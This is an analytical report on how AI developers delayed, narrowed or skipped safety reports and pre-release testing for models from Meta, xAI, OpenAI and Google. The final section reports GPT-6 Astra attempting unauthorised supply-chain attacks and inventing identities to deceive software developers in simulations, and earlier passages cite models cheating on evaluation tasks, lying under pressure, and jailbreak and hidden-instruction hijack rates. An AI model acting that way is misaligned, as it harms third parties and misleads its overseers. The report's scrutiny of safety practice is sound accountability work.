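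The evaluation results in the report are incomplete. In the April post, Meta had promised "all of our evaluation results". It had also described tests against its long-standing content rules on subjects such as violence and child safety, and claimed strong safeguards in every category it measured. In the report, Meta wrote that it was not providing quantitative results for these tests. It said only that it had set internal risk thresholds, partly by comparison with competing systems, and had made sure that Meta AI met its standards. The report therefore contains three of the four promised items in full and the fourth in part, or somewhat more than 75% of what Meta promised.

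Meta also deferred a full assessment of Muse Spark for CB-3, the development of novel biological weapons. It wrote that the model might pose similar risks in this area, but that it would carry out the full assessment only "when triggered by future deployments". Meta explained that it was offering the model through its own products and not through an API, which lets other companies build a model into their software. Yet on 8 April Meta had announced a private API preview for selected users. Such a preview is much smaller than a public release, and Meta may have watched those users closely, but the report does not mention them where it describes a deployment without an API.

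For most of the risks, the Muse Spark case is the simplest of the four gaps described earlier. Meta says its staff had finished the tests and put the safeguards in place before launch, and it published the report later. For CB-3, the assessment was still unfinished at launch.

### The reports for Contemplating and Muse Spark 1.1

Meta promised in the April report to publish additional reports if it deployed the model in substantially different ways or released versions that might carry different risks. It has done so at least twice.

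The first concerned Contemplating, a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem in parallel. On 8 April Meta announced the mode, published its scores on hard scientific questions and said that it would roll out gradually. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 3 June, 56 days later. The mode may have been public for as much as that whole period, but Meta's wording in June ("We therefore release Muse Spark Contemplating") suggests that the lag between release and report could have been far shorter. Either way, Meta published the mode's capability scores eight weeks before its safety results.

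The Contemplating report is narrower than the April one because Meta repeated only the tests that it expected longer reasoning to affect. It reached the same verdicts as in April, both before and after safeguards. The model's virology score rose from 49.7% to 51.9%, and its score on a test about dangerous human pathogens rose from 55.7% to 60.9%. Its refusal rate on biological requests fell from 98% to 95.4%, and its score on MASK, the honesty test that xAI also uses, fell from 89.1% to 82.5%. Meta did not repeat the practical hacking tests. It assumed that the mode had the same hacking skill as the ordinary model, because users could reach it only through a chat window and could not connect their own tools. Meta also postponed the full CB-3 assessment again.

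Meta published its safety report on time for Muse Spark 1.1. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is dated 9 July 2026, the same day Fortune (2026) covered the release. Meta offered the model to outside developers through an API and based its assessment on that use because it gives people the most freedom to connect the model to their own software. Meta found that without safeguards it could no longer rule out "high risk" in cybersecurity, in addition to chemical and biological weapons. The model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, had risen from 65.4% to 92.9%. Meta again judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" with new safeguards in place.

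Several of the weaknesses described in the April report had shrunk. The rate of harmful actions in the simulations fell from 47.7% to 1.1%, and the jailbreak success rate fell from 25.2% to 0.5%. The 25.2% is from Meta's July report. Its April report gave 44.6% for the same model, so the two reports probably used different versions or settings of the test.

It is less clear whether Meta followed through on CB-3. A public API is a wider deployment, which by the April report's logic should have triggered the full assessment. In the July report's summary of its chemical and biological results, Meta kept the "high risk" verdict for CB-1 and CB-2 but gave none for CB-3. Meta wrote that the new model brought no qualitatively new risks in this area. But it had not fully assessed the old model for CB-3, so that comparison cannot replace the missing assessment.

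### Grok 4: 42 days without a card

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok models. After it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, researchers at rival laboratories criticised it publicly. Competitors have an obvious interest in such criticism, but anyone could check their complaint, because there was no document.

Part of the dispute was whether xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities at all. News outlets disagreed on whether Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, had confirmed or denied that it had. xAI's August model card includes results on biology, chemistry, hacking and persuasion, so the company had run such tests by 20 August. The card does not give dates for the tests or show that any took place before the release on 9 July.

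The model card's wording suggests that its results describe Grok 4 as it stood in August. xAI said the results applied to versions "now available to our customers", and listed the safeguards in place "as of this writing". One of these was a set of standing instructions telling the model which requests to refuse, and xAI found that adding it greatly reduced harmful answers. With the instructions and filters in place, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful questions in xAI's test. The card doesn't say when xAI added each safeguard, so it is unclear whether this score also applies to the model the public was using on 9 July. If xAI added some safeguards after that date, early users had a less safe model whose behaviour remains undocumented.

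The biology results mattered most during the 42 days. xAI named Grok 4's "expert-level biology capabilities" as its area of highest concern. On the text questions of the virology test, the model scored 60% through the API and 71% in the consumer version, around three times the experts' 22.1%. xAI had added filters against biological and chemical weapons requests and judged the overall risk low. It did not test radiological or nuclear capabilities, reasoning that governments restrict both the information and the materials. The safety of both Grok 4 and Muse Spark depended on safeguards, but only Meta published a refusal figure on launch day.

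The August card also contained an error that xAI did not disclose for another three months. In its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, 131 days after Grok 4's release, xAI admitted that its earlier cards had reported refusal results for English prompts only, although it had described the test as covering six languages. The error affected one of Grok 4's most reassuring scores. When xAI ran the full test on Grok 4.1, the model answered 7% of harmful questions in its reasoning mode and 5% without reasoning. xAI warned that these figures were not comparable with the old ones and gave no corrected figure for Grok 4.

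### The later Grok cards

xAI was more punctual with its next two models. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and the Grok 4.1 card have dates at or near the launches, and in both xAI wrote plainly that it had tested before release. Both were variants or updates of Grok 4, so xAI could reuse most of its tests and much of its text. Grok 4.20 came with another long delay.

| Model | First public access | Date on the card | Lag | When xAI says it tested |
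|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | Not stated |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | Little or none | Before release, on a near-final version |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | Little or none | Before deployment |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026, as a beta | 7 April 2026 | 38 to 65 days | Throughout training; most results come from the final version |
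| Grok 4.5 | By 14 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Unclear | Not stated |

The cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast are marked "last updated", so earlier versions may have existed. If so, the real lags would be shorter.

For Grok 4.20 the start date matters, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI opened the beta to users of its apps in February 2026. Counted from then, the lag is between 38 and 65 days, depending on the day in February. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company described the model as publicly available through its web and mobile apps, and mentioned the API only when it listed the channels to which its usage policy applies. A software developer who waited for the API would count a shorter lag than an app user, and would count none if xAI opened it on or after 7 April. The table uses the app date. (Whether a card this late breached California's new publication deadline is a separate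 question, which depends on the wording of the law.)

Unless stated otherwise, xAI reported results for the final version of Grok 4.20. If it changed the model between the February beta and April, the card does not document the earlier versions. xAI also gave an early version to outside testers, who probed its refusals and looked for deception and scheming. It did not name the testers or publish their findings.

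xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July and marked as revised on 20 July. Some coverage that month described the model as launching without a card, and if it did, xAI had apparently published one by mid-July. By then programmers could use Grok 4.5 through the API and in the coding tool Cursor, and xAI planned to add it to its consumer apps later.

### What xAI's cards leave out

xAI's safety reports have not consistently covered more when they were published sooner after launch. The table compares five measures that xAI reported for Grok 4 and later kept, changed or dropped. For the first three, a lower score is safer. A higher virology score means more knowledge that someone could misuse. The Grok 4 figures are for the API version. Those for the other models are for the reasoning version where there is a choice (for Grok 4.20, the single-agent version).

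| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions hijack the model (AgentDojo) | 2% | 0% | 5% | 33% | Not reported |
| Carries out harmful multi-step tasks (AgentHarm) | 14% | 8% | 14% | 30% | Not reported |
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 47% | 49% | 27% | 0.67%, graded differently |
| Political bias | 0.36 out of 1 | 0.79 out of 1 | Not reported | Not reported | 20.4% on another test |
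| Virology test | 60% | 54.5% | 61% | 54% | 65.5% |

Grok 4.20's late model card reported the worst results of the series on the first two measures. Hidden instructions hijacked the model in a third of attempts, up from 5% for Grok 4.1. The model carried out 30% of openly malicious tasks, about twice the earlier rate. People who connected the beta to their email or files before 7 April had no published warning of this. xAI wrote that it would explore further protections, including real-time monitoring, but set no date or target.

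xAI left both tests out of the Grok 4.5 card. It advertised that model as highly capable of independent work, and sold it first to programmers, who routinely let such models read outside material and run commands. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the fault in Grok 4.20 has been fixed. The card does contain a new test of jailbreaks, in which the model complied with 0.73% of requests that it should have refused, but that result does not cover hidden instructions.

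xAI also left political bias out of its next two cards after a poor result. The score had more than doubled from Grok 4 to Grok 4 Fast, and xAI gave no reason for the omission. It reported political bias again in July 2026, but with a different test and a different scale. xAI also changed how it grades MASK, and no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. That definition may well be fairer, but it makes it impossible to tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% is due to the model being more honest.

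xAI also became less specific about the filters that protect against biological and chemical misuse. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported that its filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests, and 20% when the requester added text designed to fool it. For Grok 4.20 it claimed that the filter caught "almost all direct requests" and gave no percentage for either case. For Grok 4.5 it returned to giving figures, though for the safeguards as a whole: the system correctly refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry requests.

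xAI interpreted similar virology scores differently for two of its models. In August 2025, it called biology its area of highest concern when Grok 4 scored 60%. In July 2026, it described Grok 4.5's knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold" at 65.5%, without stating the threshold. The test versions differed, since Grok 4's score came from text questions only and Grok 4.5's model card describes problems that include images. Meta had classed its unprotected model as high risk, with a score of 49.7% on the same test and results from further tests that xAI did not run.

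## Releases the developer said needed no new safety report

Meta and xAI published their safety reports late. A developer can instead decide that a release needs no safety report of its own, which leaves outsiders without a report to expect or a deadline to check. OpenAI decided this about GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think without publishing safety results, and at first said that its tests of an older model already covered the update.

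### GPT-4.1 and the "frontier" label

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers through its API on 14 April 2025 and presented it as a clear improvement on GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own comparison, paid graders preferred websites made by GPT-4.1 to those made by GPT-4o 80% of the time. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so OpenAI would not publish a separate system card for it.

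Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave fuller reasons when the company added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later. Maginative's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it, performed "at parity with GPT-4o" on standard safety tests, and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence".

OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, in the same week as GPT-4.1 and did publish a system card for it, reporting that o3 had not reached the High threshold in any of the three areas the company tracks. A weaker model should also stay below those thresholds, so Heidecke's argument is reasonable for dangerous capabilities. It is less convincing for behaviour, because a less intelligent model can still be easier to jailbreak or more likely to give harmful answers.

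Outside researchers soon found hints of such a difference. According to *Tests Suggest OpenAI’s GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o*, a team led by the AI researcher Owain Evans trained GPT-4.1 further on insecure code, after which it gave more "misaligned responses", for instance on gender roles. The security start-up SplxAI also found evidence that the model could be more misaligned than GPT-4o, according to the encyclopedia article *GPT 4.1*. The Evans result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 behaves badly without this extra training. But two models can score the same on a company's standard tests and still differ on tests the company did not run.

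Mowshowitz liked GPT-4.1 and called its smaller version "an excellent practical model" in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*. But he thought OpenAI had done too little safety testing, and wrote that he "hate[s] the precedent this sets". The precedent matters because a developer that decides for itself which models are at the frontier also decides which ones need a safety report.

It is unclear whether the White House commitments of 2023 required OpenAI to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. They cover the model if "frontier" means the frontier in July 2023, but arguably not if it means the frontier when GPT-4.1 was released, because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks earlier.

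### What the Safety Evaluations Hub added

OpenAI did publish some safety results for GPT-4.1. On 14 May 2025, 30 days after the API release, it opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page for comparing its models' scores. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* mentions GPT-4.1 among the models on the page. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI as saying that system cards describe a model at launch, while the hub would let the company share figures continuously.

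The hub opened with four kinds of text-based test, according to *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking*. They covered harmful content, jailbreaks, invented facts and the "instruction hierarchy", the order in which a model should obey conflicting instructions. GPT-4.1's results were mixed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* gives it a score of 0.96 against jailbreak prompts collected from people, but 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test on which GPT-4o-mini and o3 did better. The model scored 0.71 on following the system's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them.

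OpenAI put these scores on the hub after developers had been building products on GPT-4.1 for a month. None of the four kinds of test measures dangerous capabilities, so the hub did not replace a system card, and readers still had to rely on the comparison with o3. OpenAI promised to update the page "periodically" without naming an interval, so nobody can say when an update is overdue.

OpenAI kept GPT-4.1 available for a fairly long time after saying it needed no safety report. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give 13 February 2026 as the date for removing it from ChatGPT and announce no change for API customers.

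OpenAI has since published system cards for non-flagship releases, including the update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers a fast everyday model and has sections on disallowed content, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and health.

### Deep Think in 2025: separate tests before release

Deep Think is a mode in which a Gemini model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, usually for a few minutes, before it answers. In 2025 Google treated it as needing its own safety tests. The version for Gemini 2.5 had a separate model card, and The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that Google's analysis had raised new safety questions.

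Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) identifies 2.5 Deep Think as the first model to reach the company's warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not initially rule out that the model had also reached the actual threshold, the critical capability level, but further analysis showed that it had not. Gemini 2.5 Pro had stayed below the warning level in this area, so tests of that model alone would not have revealed that Deep Think had reached it.

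Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 but at first gave Gemini 3 Deep Think only to safety testers, according to its launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. Google said it needed "extra time for safety evaluations and input from safety testers" (quoted in 9to5Google, 2025). On 4 December, Doshi (2025) announced in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* that subscribers to Google AI Ultra, which costs $250 a month, could use the mode.

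### The update of 12 February 2026

Ten weeks later Google released a much stronger Deep Think. Ultra subscribers got it in the Gemini app, and Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* invited researchers, engineers and companies to apply for API access. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) reports the model's results on reasoning, mathematics, code, physics and chemistry, but contains no safety results.

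The most striking score was on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, where the updated mode solved 84.6%. Gemini 3 Pro had solved 31.1%, but the fairer comparison is with the December version of Deep Think, which had solved 45.1%. The gain was smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, where Deep Think rose from 41.0% to 48.4% without tools.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the version then in force, commits the company to a further risk assessment when a new version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The stated reason is that such a change may undermine the company's earlier reasons for accepting the model's risks. The company need not repeat steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate".

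The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that model's existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch".

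Mowshowitz gives a slightly different account in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. He reports that Google corrected its first statement, and that it did not think the increase in capability triggered its framework but had run extra tests anyway and would share them soon. He welcomed the tests but found both the claim that they were optional and the delay in sharing them "unacceptable". He also quotes Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, who worried about the incentives because a company that discloses risks attracts criticism while one that publishes nothing may escape it.

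In its framework, Google commits to assessing a stronger version but not to publishing the assessment. If Google ran adequate tests before 12 February, it probably kept to the framework, whatever it thought the framework required. But outsiders could not check this on launch day, and the first answer had given them reason to doubt it.

### Which model was running in Deep Think

On 19 February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a full evaluation under the framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode". Google does not say in the card which model the 12 February update used.

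The Midas Project inferred that it was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Mowshowitz treats this as established. If it was, then in Gallagher's words people "appear to have had access to an unannounced frontier model" for seven days, while Google referred them to tests of that model's predecessor. In *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, Swagath (2026) also links the two releases, describing the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation of the new model.

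The puzzle scores support the inference:

| Model | First public access | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 4 December 2025 | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | 12 February 2026 | 84.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 77.1% |

The first Deep Think cost about 100 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro and scored 14 percentage points higher, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. The updated Deep Think gained a further 39.5 points, which would be hard to get from longer reasoning alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an ordinary model, came close to the updated Deep Think's score, so a better underlying model would explain most of the jump. This evidence is circumstantial. Google's first answer might have been loosely true, because Google based Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro.

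Whether Google followed through depends on which model the update ran on. If it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the card provides the missing results seven days late. If it ran on Gemini 3 Pro, the card covers a different system and the extra tests remain unpublished. Even in the first case, the follow-up is thin. The dangerous capability results fill about two pages, and for more detail Google refers readers to its Gemini 3 Pro report, which it wrote three months before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out.

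### When an older model's results carry over

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought Google's critics were missing the point. He wrote this when people still believed the update was Gemini 3 Pro with more computing power per question. As Mowshowitz quotes him, anyone willing to pay for enough computing can already build a system on top of existing models that goes far beyond Deep Think. Brown argued that developers should therefore measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing and good scaffolding. A new mode would then change little about the risk, he thought, except that casual users could get good scaffolding more easily.

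Brown's argument supports reusing Gemini 3 Pro's original safety tests for Deep Think only if they were demanding enough to cover it. Mowshowitz replied that if outsiders could already match Google's scaffolding, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with something similar at its first release, and that if they could not, Deep Think needed its own tests. He added that working out how to use so much computing is a large part of the work, so a ready-made product also helps malicious users.

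Google had shown with Gemini 3 Pro how a developer can justify reusing results. It ran its full set of weapons tests on an earlier version of that model, checked that the final version was not materially more capable, and ran a few more tests on the final version as a precaution. Google DeepMind published this explanation with the results. For the February update, Google gave outsiders no comparable evidence, and the published benchmarks suggested a large change.

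The safety margin in Google's warning levels does not fully justify reuse either, because Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the warning level for cyberattacks. Google therefore needed new cyberattack tests, and it ran them for Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think.

Comparing the published results for the two Pro models shows how much Google would have missed by reusing the older results. Except on cyberattacks, the 3.1 Pro results come from tests in Deep Think mode, so they reflect changes in both the model and the mode.

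| Area | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate, occasionally actionable information | Highly accurate and actionable information, but incomplete at critical stages |
| Cyberattacks | Past the warning level | Past the warning level, with greater capability |
| Manipulation (highest odds ratio for changing beliefs, against a non-AI baseline) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
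| AI research (average score relative to humans) | 1.04 | 1.27 |
| Awareness of its own situation | 3 of 11 challenges solved | Almost 100% success on three challenges that no other model had solved consistently |

Google concluded that neither model had reached a critical capability level, so the old verdicts turned out to apply to the new model too. But in four of the five areas, the new model was more capable than the November results indicated. In one AI research task, for example, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution.

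The cyberattack tests also support part of Brown's case. Once Google DeepMind took the cost of computing into account, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it, and even with a lot of computing, the mode did not make the model more capable. The ordinary model's result was therefore a good guide to the mode. For weapons, the ordinary model's result had not been a good guide to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so a developer can't assume in advance which areas a reasoning mode will affect.

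### What triggers a new assessment

Two months after the dispute, Google changed its rule for when a later version of a model needs a full assessment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, requires one if the version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google also believes that the increase "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. In the 2025 text, the possibility of undermining that justification was the reason for the rule. Making it a condition gave Google more room to decline a new assessment.

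Under the new wording, Google could accept that a jump from 45.1% to 84.6% is a material increase and still decide that no full assessment is necessary. This has some merit, since solving abstract puzzles is very different from making a weapon. But Google has to judge, before running the full tests, whether they might change its conclusion. It says it "may" first run lighter versions of its dangerous capability tests to find out, but doesn't commit to doing so.

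Other changes make the rule clearer or stricter. Google now says it checks for material changes after completing a round of post-training, the later stage of a model's training. It also lists computing power among the aids it seeks to give a model during tests, which partly meets Brown's proposal. And it defines versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably count as a version of Gemini 3 Pro under that definition, so the two conditions would apply to it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research institute GovAI, welcomes the clearer process but objects that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

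Other developers' promises about publication leave them varying amounts of discretion. OpenAI promised to release test results "for major deployments", so it can decide that a model like GPT-4.1 is not major. Anthropic had less discretion under version 2.2 of its framework, in which it promised summaries "when we deploy a model".

xAI used a classification to exempt a model from a safety limit instead of a report. One week after it set its 50% limit for dishonesty on MASK, Gallagher writes, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks the danger of losing control is arguably greater for models that act independently, as coding models often do.

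Meta repeated only some of its Muse Spark tests on Contemplating, its counterpart to Deep Think, but those tests showed that the mode refused fewer dangerous biological requests.

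## Testing still unfinished when the model was released

Google and its critics disagreed about whether the Deep Think update needed new tests. In other cases, everyone agreed that the model needed testing, but there was little time for it. OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o into one week in 2024. METR could examine OpenAI's o3 only briefly in 2025. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could not confirm that the company had repaired the model's safeguards. AISI had not finished some of its experiments on GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI released it that September.

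### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Three people familiar with the matter said in a Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing procedure for catastrophic risks because OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the sources, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

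A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which handles safety tests, told the Post that the company had "squeezed" the schedule to make the launch date and was rethinking its whole approach (Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*). A company spokesman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but said OpenAI had cut no corners (Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*).

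The disagreement was therefore about whether a week was enough. Automated question sets can run in that time, but GPT-4o's tests also needed human evaluators, and adding computers doesn't speed up their work. Outsiders could not judge for themselves at the launch in May because OpenAI did not publish the system card until August 2024. A White House spokeswoman told the Post that the president expected companies to keep their voluntary promises on independent testing and transparency. The Washington Examiner pointed out that only the companies could make sure they kept those promises.

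OpenAI now publishes system cards much sooner. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated 23 April 2026 and announces the release, and OpenAI added information about safeguards for API customers a day later. The GPT-6 Astra card is also dated the day of that model's release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, a web page that collects these documents, lists several dated addenda for later versions. OpenAI has also become more willing to give up a launch date. In 2024, according to an OpenAI employee, it fitted the tests to the date, but in 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra instead.

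A report published on time can still show signs of haste. In a PDF version of the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI states its conclusion on AI self-improvement for "GPT-5.4 Thinking", the previous model. The scores beside it are for GPT-5.5, so the text is probably left over from the earlier card, but the formal conclusion is still about the wrong model.

### Anthropic's three days

Anthropic disclosed lapses of its own in October 2024, when it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished a round of evaluations three days later than the policy allowed, and had replaced the "placeholder" tests it originally planned with different ones. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a copy of the announcement on a discussion forum, also includes Anthropic's admission that it might have got slightly better performance out of the model on some tests by using standard techniques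 such as chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the model tries several times and testers keep the best attempt.

Anthropic judged in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that all of these lapses posed "minimal risk". It had spent the three days improving the tests and considered the replacement tests more accurate than the placeholders, and the results still put its models far enough from the capability thresholds.

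The first two points are persuasive. Three days matter little if the tests are better as a result, and a company should be free to replace a weak test with a good one. The weaker effort on some tests is more serious because it always makes the model look less capable, and so safer, than it is. Anthropic's answer works only when a model is so far below the threshold that a small underestimate cannot change the conclusion. Models have since come closer to the threshold. Anthropic was not certain that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below the one for novel biological weapons, so even a slightly low score could change the conclusion in that case.

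Anthropic said it had learned that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its compliance with them. Better tracking addresses the lapse directly. Flexibility is harder to assess, because a more flexible policy also reduces the number of things that count as a lapse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024 and describes the company's approach to governing risk as "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has separate sections on the timing of risk reports and on outside reviewers' timing and access.

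This is one of the few deferrals whose overrun can be calculated, because the policy had set a schedule, which Anthropic missed by three days. OpenAI's critics could say that a week was too short to test GPT-4o, but they had no published minimum to compare it with. Nobody outside Anthropic had publicly pointed out the delay before the company reported it, as far as the announcement shows, and nobody outside the company judged how much it mattered.

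### METR's brief look at o3

METR published its evaluation of o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025 and called it "preliminary". TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's explanation that it had done the work "in a relatively short time" and had used only simple scaffolding. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores. It also warned that testing a model's capabilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

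METR does not seem to have published a full follow-up evaluation of o3 in the next three months, though it had not promised one. It published a newsletter on 5 June about recent models that cheat on its tasks to get impossibly high scores, and another on 14 July about how the length of task that AI can complete varies between subject areas. Both may have drawn on further work with o3, but neither is a second evaluation of the model. METR had also called its results for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet preliminary two weeks before its o3 results, so OpenAI was not the only developer whose models had received only preliminary testing from METR.

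Readers used the preliminary result anyway. Commenters on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a forum post that linked to it, were soon debating whether AI's abilities on well-defined tasks now doubled every four months instead of every seven.

The main drawback of a short testing window is that testers have less time to learn how to get the best from a model, which involves choosing its tools, reading the transcripts, seeing where it got stuck and changing the set-up. Limits on computing can also keep testers from seeing a model's best performance. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and even how fast the whole field appears to advance. The institute had seen this when it tested GPT-5.5 before release, allowing the model up to 100 million tokens (the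 short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at breaking into a simulated network. According to OpenAI, performance was still improving as the model approached that limit. GPT-5.5 completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in 1 of 10 attempts, and it would probably have scored higher with more tokens.

Hard tests can also take a long time to run. On a network that AISI built later, successful attacks took GPT-6 Astra a median of 42.6 hours. Testers with three days could run many attempts at once, but they would have little time to learn from the first batch and complete a second.

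### A repair to GPT-5.5 that outsiders could not confirm

AISI found a fault in GPT-5.5's safeguards but could not confirm before release that OpenAI had fixed it. The institute tested both the model's capabilities and the safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. After six hours of expert work, it found a general way around the safeguards. OpenAI then made several changes, but the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration problem, so AISI "was unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". OpenAI released the model and disclosed all of this in the system card.

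OpenAI deserves credit for the disclosure, since nobody else would have known that a check was missing. OpenAI also had some evidence that the repair worked. Other outside experts had attacked the cyber safeguards in separate campaigns, and OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious attack that they had found and verified. That is a useful test of whether known attacks still succeed, but it can't show whether the institute's testers would have found a new one with another six hours on the repaired system. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group judged the repair and concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently.

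A fix needs its own test because it may block the exact requests the testers used but miss slight variations, or work in the laboratory but be set up wrongly in the product. The configuration problem in the version for AISI shows that setup mistakes happen. When testers find a fault close to launch, the developer usually has time to write a fix but may not have time for a second round of expert testing.

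OpenAI gave no date for the missing check and said only that it "remains committed to working with UK AISI on safeguards". AISI published an article on GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities soon after the launch, but no article title on its blog up to 26 October 2026 mentions a repeat test of the model's safeguards. The two organisations may have done one privately, or AISI may have moved on to testing GPT-5.6, which replaced GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's leading model. Either way, the public still has no outside confirmation six months after the release.

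For the capability tests, OpenAI did give both AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a version representative of the one it would launch, and a second version that refused fewer cyber requests. Short deadlines often make it difficult to test a representative version, because developers keep training a model until shortly before launch, and testers who need several weeks have to start on an earlier version.

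### What was finished when GPT-6 Astra came out

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began rolling it out on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI summarised the findings in the system card that day. AISI did not publish its full account until 28 September, when it reported that the model had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

The simulations put Astra in a difficult cybersecurity test where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs the model attempted a supply-chain attack, trying to get malicious code into open-source software that other people use and that was not part of the test. It invented identities to deceive the software's developers. Nothing reached the real internet, because other AI models simulated all the responses.

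Help Net Security's later article *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's system card had put Astra's figure at 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. The figures probably differ because the two reports counted different sets of runs or different stages of an attack. On launch day, readers had only OpenAI's lower figures for Astra, and its summary did not compare them with results for other models.

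That comparison mattered because OpenAI had presented Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test, Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never had. Socket, which sells protection against supply chain attacks, objected in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI had left the independent findings out of its launch announcement. They were in the system card, but not in the seven-point overview at its start. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's account of its alignment tests and added that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

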